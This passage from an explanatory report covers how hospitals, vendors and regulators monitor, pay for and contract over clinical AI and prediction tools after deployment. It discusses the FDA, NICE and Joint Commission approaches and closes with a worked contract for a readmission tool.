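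Coleman calls a device unpredictable if it can give different outputs for identical inputs, either at once or after a long interval. Generative AI often does this, and so does a model that keeps learning, but a fixed regression does not. The VA's score would have given a veteran with the same record the same risk in 2016 and 2020, so it would have been exempt from the extra surveillance for unpredictable devices even as its PPV fell by four points. The first Epic sepsis model would also have been exempt.

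The tests have the same weakness. Coleman suggests saving money by rerunning the data from the device's original FDA review, though he would allow hospitals to add their own data. This would show whether a learning model's performance had drifted, but a fixed model would always pass because its results on any stored test set never change.

Coleman is right that nobody can watch every device equally closely, and his registry would be useful for fixed models too. But close surveillance should instead focus on tools whose wrong predictions can do serious harm and that depend on things that change often, such as staff behaviour, test ordering or the event rate. A fixed sepsis model meets both conditions, while a program that measures bone length on an X-ray meets neither, even if its answer varies slightly each time.

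### Adoption with an end date

Britain is trying a compromise between requiring trials first and allowing every device. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments and devices to use, can recommend a promising device for a fixed period while hospitals and companies gather evidence. It then reassesses whether to recommend the device for routine use.

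The draft guidance that NICE published on 23 October 2026 under the title *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect prostate cancer on MRI* covers tools that mark suspicious areas on a scan for the radiologist, who makes the final decision. According to pharmaphorum's *Five AI tools to spot prostate cancer backed for NHS use*, the draft supports five of them for two years and calls for more research on two others. During that time, the five must demonstrate their accuracy in ordinary practice and their effect on the number of biopsies, the wait for a diagnosis, radiologists' workload and patients' outcomes.

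This is a much broader list than most AI devices face. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to NICE draft guidance and evidence generation plan*, the urologist Prabhakar Rajan says that the evidence is still limited and promising accuracy should not be confused with better outcomes for patients. Two years should be enough to count biopsies and measure waiting times, but it is far too short to show whether fewer men die, because almost everyone whose prostate cancer is found at the earliest stage survives for at least five years.

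NICE's scope, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect prostate cancer on MRI* (2026), also shows why even fixed imaging tools need monitoring. All the tools use fixed algorithms that cannot learn from patients during use, but the makers warn that metal implants, poor images and non-standard scans can impair several of them. Some hospitals now scan without a contrast agent, and not every tool handles scans with and without it equally well. A hospital that changed how it scans could therefore make a tool perform worse without changing the software.

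The products are also changing. The March scope lists DeepHealth's Prostate Suite, formerly Quantib Prostate, with one component still awaiting regulatory approval. By October the company's entry was called DeepHealth Prostate. In an evidence plan for other AI software, NICE asks companies to report any significant change to the software that could affect the results. It also checks every year that they are collecting the data, and may withdraw its guidance if they fall behind. The prostate tools need conditions at least as strict, because otherwise the evidence in 2028 may describe products that no longer exist.

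Healthcare Management's *NICE conditionally recommends AI tools that spot warning signs of bowel cancer* describes a similar arrangement for five tools that look for growths during bowel examinations, with four years to collect evidence. NICE removed a product called Red dot from its guidance on AI for chest X-rays because it was no longer available in the UK. Drug companies rarely give up a product so easily after spending years on trials.

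An end date also works only if someone is willing to enforce it. The FDA can approve a drug early based on a substitute measure, on condition that the company runs a further trial. It approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, this way in 2011. The further trial found no benefit in 2019, but Makena stayed on the market until 2023. NICE has less power than the FDA, because withdrawing its guidance would not make a device illegal to sell or use. Radiologists may also have come to depend on the device by then.

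The trial period is nevertheless the best time to find out whether a tool helps, because many hospitals will not have it yet. NICE's comparison is with a radiologist working without AI, and if nearly every hospital has a tool after two years, few will be left for that comparison. If hospitals adopt the tools when they like, the keen and well-staffed ones will go first, and their results will look good whether or not the software contributed. Introducing the tools to hospitals in random order would cost little more and give a much fairer comparison.

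## Who should monitor a tool, who should pay, and what should the contract say?

Software vendors, medical physicists, laboratory directors and drug companies all charge for looking after what they sell or run. Hospitals usually look after prediction tools themselves if they have the staff, and many don't.

### How many hospitals check their tools?

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed 2,203 replies from 2025 to the American Hospital Association's annual survey of hospital information technology. About two-thirds of hospitals used predictive AI (69% in the paper's main table, 66% in its text). Of these, 74% had models from the vendor of their patient records system, 68% had models from another company and 55% had some of their own, so many hospitals have to look after tools from several sources. Hospitals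 that belonged to a group were 24 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI than similar independent ones.

*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports the latest figures on checking, from the 2024 survey. Of hospitals with such models, 71% had evaluated all or most of them for accuracy, up from 63% a year earlier, and 57% had done so for bias, up from 45%. Only 58% had evaluated all or most of their models after installation. The table breaks down the 2024 answers.

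| Type of hospital | Checked accuracy | Checked bias | Evaluated after installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 100 to 399 beds | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a hospital group | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Uses Epic's records system | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Uses another records system | 52% | 45% | 49% |

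Belonging to a group matters much more than size, presumably because one data team can serve every hospital in the group. Hospitals with tools built in-house also reported local checks more often than those with tools from their records vendor, according to an analysis of the 2023 survey described in Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Customers of Epic, a records vendor, still do well in the table, probably because many of them are large hospital groups.

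These figures may overstate how well hospitals check their models. One person answered for each hospital, a single test counted as an evaluation, and 18% did not know whether anyone had evaluated their models after installation. Interviews with experts suggest that the checks are often basic. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025) found that most institutions monitored their models ad hoc. An informatics chief at a major academic hospital recalled that nobody there had monitored anything about five years earlier, so they began with one check a year. A report covered by Pennic (2026), in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, found that 93% of health systems had deployed AI but fewer than half had a dedicated data environment for testing it.

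### What does maintenance cost?

Hospitals seldom publish what they spend on maintenance. *From surveillance to intelligence* (2026), a review of machine learning for tracking drug-resistant infections, says that the larger and more regular costs usually come after deployment and that rigorous evidence on the costs of health AI is limited. The few published figures measure different things.

Stanford researchers reported in 2022 that auditing two models for reliability and fairness took 115 hours of staff time over eight to ten months, or about 58 hours per model. A hospital that audited 20 tools this way every year would need 1,150 hours, or roughly two-thirds of a full-time job. At a salary of $100,000, that would cost about $64,000, or $3,200 per tool, excluding staff benefits, repairs and any trial of whether the tools help patients. By comparison, nurses in the earlier example of 10,000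 patients spend 167 hours a year reviewing alerts from a single tool.

A small hospital with three tools would need only a tenth of a data scientist's time, but it is hard to hire someone for so few hours.

Support can cost more than the software. *Paying for clinical AI* (2026) describes an academic health system that gave more than 2,400 clinicians a note-drafting program with no apparent charge per user, but needed a ten-person team to install it, train staff and fix problems. Another institution, which ran AI on its own equipment, spent more than $100,000 a year on salaries and more than $200,000 on servers. A readmission score needs far less computing power but still needs people. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (2026) cites UW Health in Wisconsin, which uses dashboards and a weekly review. The paper warns that treating this work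 as general IT overhead can hide whether staff have time for it.

Vendors' own cost figures should be read with caution. *Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence* (2026) puts the cost of a Korean tool that predicts deaths in intensive care at about $890 per admission, but the developer supplied that figure as an assumption, so it doesn't show what a hospital would spend.

### Should the developer or the hospital answer for performance?

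When the FDA asked for comments on generative AI in 2026, groups representing hospitals and doctors argued that developers should be responsible for safety and performance because they are best equipped to evaluate their products (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association also called for manufacturers to be accountable (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*).

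The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) argues that a hospital cannot easily find flaws in a model it can't see into, and that rural and other small hospitals may lack the staff to try. The association wants vendors held to standards that specify how to measure performance, what results should lead to further investigation, and what vendors must tell users.

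That is reasonable, but the same letter asks the FDA to exempt clinical decision-support tools from the standards, partly because hospitals may need some of them for only about six months. Many prediction tools reach hospitals as decision support, including Epic's sepsis models. The first of those models was still running at more than 100 organisations after seven years. If the FDA did everything the AHA asks, the vendors of many of these tools would have no new duty to monitor them.

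Developers mostly accept that somebody should monitor, but they resist fixed rules. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) told the FDA that few protocols establish who should monitor generative tools after deployment, or how. It prefers partnerships between the agency, developers and hospitals to burdensome mandates. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks for requirements that are proportional to risk and for industry to help set evaluation standards. It warns that sharp boundaries between risk categories would tempt manufacturers to design products around those boundaries. Developers and health systems are less separate than they look, because the Chamber represents both.

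The developers' best argument for having hospitals do some of the monitoring is that only the hospital knows what happened to its patients. A vendor can see that its software produced a score of 30, but not that the patient came back a week later, that the laboratory changed a test kit or that nobody reads the alerts at weekends. In their paper on generative AI, Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues propose that developers track drift and hospitals check that the tool is safe in their workflow, though they acknowledge that separate stores of data may limit monitoring across organisations. Most of them work for Google, which would benefit from this division, but Davis and colleagues, who work in a hospital, also wrote in 2022 that health systems have both a right and a duty to monitor the models they use, wherever those came from.

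The vendor and the hospital have to monitor the tool together, because the vendor knows the model and can compare results across customers, while the hospital has the outcomes and controls the inputs. It makes sense for the vendor to be responsible for faults in the model and the hospital for its data and how staff use the tool, as long as the hospital sends the vendor its outcomes and the vendor has to act on them.

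### How liability shifts to the hospital

If a tool fails to warn of a problem and an American patient is harmed, the patient will usually sue the doctor and the hospital. A court asks whether the doctor gave the care a competent doctor would have given. The hospital can be liable for its employees' mistakes, and sometimes for choosing or maintaining its equipment carelessly. Suing the vendor is harder, because a doctor made the final decision and American courts have not consistently treated software as a product. Few courts have ruled on prediction tools.

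The contract often shifts more of the burden to the hospital. Vendors commonly exclude indirect losses and cap what they will pay at about a year's fees. Some also ask the hospital to cover the vendor's costs if a patient sues. Suppose a hospital pays $60,000 a year for a tool, and a patient wins $1 million from the hospital because of a fault in the model. Under a one-year cap, the hospital can recover at most $60,000 from the vendor, and it or its insurer must pay the other $940,000.

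A vendor with so little at stake has less reason to look for faults, while the hospital has more at stake but less information. Doctors may distrust software partly because they could be liable when its advice is wrong, as Silcox, Rai and Sharma point out in *Trust, but Verify* (2020), a guide from Duke University. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 88% of doctors said evidence of safety and efficacy was important for adopting AI.

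Liability can also discourage monitoring. If a hospital finds that 40% more patients are having the event than the tool predicted and does nothing for six months, a patient's lawyer may use the hospital's own report against it. But failing to monitor is a poor defence when most hospitals say they check their tools, because a court may come to regard checking as ordinary care. A hospital is safest if it monitors the tool and records its response to each alarm.

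European law is moving more of the risk to makers. A revised EU directive counts software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A maker can be liable if it fails to supply an update needed for safety, and it cannot use a contract to escape liability to an injured person. A hospital would still need a contract to recover its own losses, such as the cost of replacing the tool.

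### Sharing the work

Small hospitals need to pool their outcome data and their staff. Davis and colleagues suggest using health information exchanges, the regional networks hospitals use to share patient records. These suit readmission tools particularly well because their records show when a patient is readmitted to a different hospital. Vanderbilt's readmission count for LACE+ missed those patients.

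If 20 small hospitals shared an analyst who cost $150,000 a year, each would pay $7,500. Each hospital would still need someone to confirm that its data were arriving and to switch off the alerts.

The vendor could pool the results instead. It is already connected to every customer, and Epic has published free software that hospitals can use to test models on their own patients. But a vendor that reports on its own product has a reason to choose flattering measures. An independent testing laboratory would be more credible. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit whose members include hospitals and technology companies, has backed such laboratories and designed a standard label for models. CHAI has to show that the laboratories are independent of the members whose products they test.

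CHAI's most influential partner is the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of American hospitals. In voluntary guidance published in September 2025, the two organizations asked hospitals to set up governance for AI, protect patients' data, monitor quality, assess bias, train staff and report safety problems confidentially. Certification was to follow. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) discusses the certification rules alongside other changes hospitals face.

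The Joint Commission could require hospitals to monitor their prediction tools, rather than only advise it, because Medicare accepts its accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets federal conditions for payment. If accreditation required an inventory of tools and a yearly calibration report, most hospitals would produce them. Without shared monitoring, though, small hospitals might give up useful tools or file reports based on too few patients to be informative.

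### Reviewing generative tools like clinicians

Counting outcomes is a workable way to monitor a readmission score, but not a generative tool that writes discharge summaries, because a summary can be wrong in many ways. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues compare monitoring such tools to how hospitals review clinicians.

When a surgeon asks to perform a new operation, the hospital normally has colleagues examine the first few cases closely (focused professional practice evaluation). It then reviews figures such as complication rates at regular intervals (ongoing professional practice evaluation). If something looks wrong, the hospital returns to close review and can restrict what the surgeon does.

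A hospital could have doctors read the first few hundred summaries from a new tool and then a random sample each month. The sample must be fairly large. If 2% of summaries contain a serious error, a reviewer who reads 50 has a 36% chance of finding none, and a reviewer who reads 150 has a 5% chance.

The comparison with surgeons is useful because hospitals already have committees, records and rules for this kind of review. But a tool can change more abruptly than a surgeon's skill usually does, because the vendor can replace the underlying model between one summary and the next. Every such change should restart the close review. When one hospital finds a fault, the vendor should tell all its customers, because the same fault can appear in thousands of summaries at many hospitals. For ordinary prediction tools, reviewing a few charts is a good way to find out why alerts are wrong, but it is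 a poor substitute for counting events.

### Four ways to pay

In the United States, Medicare pays hospitals a largely fixed amount for each inpatient stay, so using a prediction tool usually brings a hospital no separate payment. AdvaMed (2026), the device makers' trade group, says that outdated Medicare rules create unnecessary barriers to AI software. Separate payments would help hospitals afford upkeep, but only if the payments depended on it, because Medicare would otherwise pay the same for a tool whose performance had drifted for three years.

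The way a hospital pays its vendor also affects whether anyone benefits from finding a decline.

| Way to pay | Incentive to find decline | Incentive to hide or ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| One-time licence | Weak, unless the vendor has a new version to sell | Repairs cost the vendor money and bring in nothing |
| Subscription with maintenance | Good, if the hospital can measure performance and leave | The vendor can collect the fee and do little |
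| Fee per use | Moderate, since staff may stop using a bad tool | The vendor loses income whenever the hospital pauses the tool |
| Payment tied to results | Strong for whatever the contract measures | Both sides gain from choosing favourable figures |

A one-time licence suits a simple score that the hospital can maintain itself. It is a poor fit for a proprietary model, because the vendor has already been paid by the time the model's performance drifts and so has less financial reason to fix it. The hospital may also keep a failing tool for longer because it has spent so much on it.

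A vendor that sells by subscription can lose revenue if a hospital is unhappy with the tool, but only if the hospital could realistically cancel. A hospital can drop a separate readmission tool much more easily than one built into its records system.

Fees per use can reward a vendor when its tool becomes less accurate. Suppose a vendor charges $40 for each patient its tool flags, and the tool flags 1,500 patients a year, so the hospital pays $60,000. If drift causes the tool to flag 2,000, the hospital pays another $20,000 for 500 more alerts, most of them probably false. Charging for each discharge avoids this, though the vendor still loses money whenever the tool is switched off.

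Payment tied to results is the hardest arrangement to get right, although it sounds the fairest. Suppose a hospital with 800 readmissions a year promises its vendor a bonus if they fall by 5%, or 40. Chance alone typically shifts the yearly number by about 28 and the difference between two years by 40, so a useless tool would earn the bonus about one year in six. A comparison with randomly chosen wards that don't yet have the tool would be much fairer, but most hospitals can't afford a trial every year. Hospitals also have mixed incentives, because Medicare cuts payments to those with too many readmissions for certain conditions, but a readmission can still bring in a fee.

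A subscription with part of the fee held back for maintenance would probably work best. The hospital could hold back $12,000 of a $60,000 fee and release $3,000 each quarter once the vendor had delivered its performance report and finished any repairs due. The vendor would get the money even if the report showed that the tool was performing worse, so it would have less reason to hide a decline.

Some hospitals also give vendors data in exchange for a tool. *Paying for clinical AI* notes that a low price may conceal the value of patient records that the vendor can use to train and sell other models. AdvaMed wants federal privacy law to count AI development as part of "health care operations", which would make such use easier. A hospital can share outcomes for monitoring without letting the vendor use them to develop other models, but the contract has to state that restriction.

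### A contract for one readmission tool

Suppose a hospital discharges 10,000 patients a year, 800 of whom return within 30 days. It is buying a tool for $60,000 a year that will flag about 1,500 patients for a nurse to call. The limits and deadlines below are examples that another hospital might reasonably change.

Before signing, the hospital should find out what the tool predicts and for whom. Health Data Management reports that Marcus Schabacker of ECRI advises buyers to ask first whether a product solves a problem their staff have. He also wants vendors to supply something like a nutrition label and buyers to talk to hospitals with similar patients and staffing. Silcox and colleagues say that the intended use and user should always be disclosed, and that buyers also need to know the type of model and whether it keeps learning. If a vendor won't reveal how the model works, they recommend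 rigorous performance tests.

The contract's definition of the outcome needs the closest reading. Silcox and colleagues describe an algorithm that used patients' healthcare costs to estimate how ill they were. Because less money had been spent on Black patients, this choice reduced the number of them identified for extra care by more than half. For the readmission tool, the contract should state whether planned returns and stays at other hospitals count as readmissions, and give the tool's accuracy for each main group of patients.

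The vendor should then test the tool on the hospital's own discharges from the previous year and run it silently for three months. That gives about 200 readmissions, enough to measure the observed-to-expected ratio (O:E) to within about 0.14. The subscription should begin only if the tool passes. The hospital should be free to share the results with other hospitals, because pooled monitoring is impossible otherwise.

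Once the tool is live, the hospital needs a copy of every prediction, with the time, model version, inputs and threshold, in a format that other software can read. The contract should require the vendor to supply this at no extra charge. In return, the hospital sends the vendor its outcomes each month, which the vendor may use only for monitoring.

The contract can then set performance limits. With 200 expected readmissions a quarter, two limits would work as follows.

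| Quarterly O:E | What happens | Chance if the tool is right | Chance if the true O:E is 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.85 or above 1.15 | Vendor and hospital investigate within 10 working days | 3% | 90% |
| Above 1.25 | Vendor repairs the tool within 30 days, or the fee stops | Well under 1% | 50% |

The vendor should not lose its fee for a low ratio of observed to expected readmissions (O:E), because the nurse's calls may be preventing readmissions. If 375 of the flagged patients would have returned without the calls, and the calls prevent a quarter of those readmissions, O:E falls to 0.88 even though the model predicts as well as before. A contractual limit on the number of flagged patients is also useful, because the hospital can check that number every week without waiting for outcomes.

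These limits would be useless for a hospital with 40 readmissions a year. It would expect 10 a quarter, and even a perfectly calibrated tool would fall outside the range of 0.85 to 1.15 by chance nearly two-thirds of the time. The hospital should ask for limits based on pooled results from similar customers.

Both sides have to give notice of changes. The vendor gives 30 days' warning of a new version, with test results and a trial copy, and lets the hospital keep the old version for another 90 days. The hospital tells the vendor before it changes a laboratory kit, a coding system or the group of patients who get a score. Urgent safety repairs can go in at once, with an explanation afterwards.

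The contract should let the hospital correct the tool's output without losing support. For example, the hospital could adjust the intercept within a set range once it has data on at least 100 recent readmissions. The hospital would be responsible for mistakes in its correction, and the vendor would remain responsible for the model. If the tool is a regulated device, the maker's authorisation must also allow such corrections.

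Schabacker asks who has the authority to intervene. A hospital should settle who may override the tool for one patient, who may suspend it and who may turn it back on. Here the discharge nurse could ignore any score, the chief quality officer could suspend the tool without the vendor's consent, and the tool would have to pass a test before it was turned back on. The fee stops during a suspension caused by the model. During any suspension, the nurse could telephone patients with a high LACE score instead, and the hospital should practise this switch in advance.

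The contract should make the vendor liable for harm caused by faults in the model, changes it did not announce and repairs it failed to make. The hospital should be liable for harm caused by using the tool on patients outside the agreed group, ignoring an alarm or sending the wrong data. The cap on the vendor's liability should reflect the possible harm, perhaps $2 million, rather than the fee. Many makers of prediction tools are small companies that could not pay that much, so the contract should also require them to carry insurance.

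The contract should also set terms for leaving the product, which *Hidden labor* lists among the burdens hospitals face after adopting AI. The hospital should be able to leave after two missed repairs, or for any reason with six months' notice, which allows time to run a replacement silently alongside the old tool. The hospital should keep its logs, and the vendor should delete the patients' data. If the vendor goes out of business, the contract can require a third party to release a stored copy of the code. The hospital could then keep using the tool for a while, but if it has nobody to maintain the model, it should use that time to find another one.
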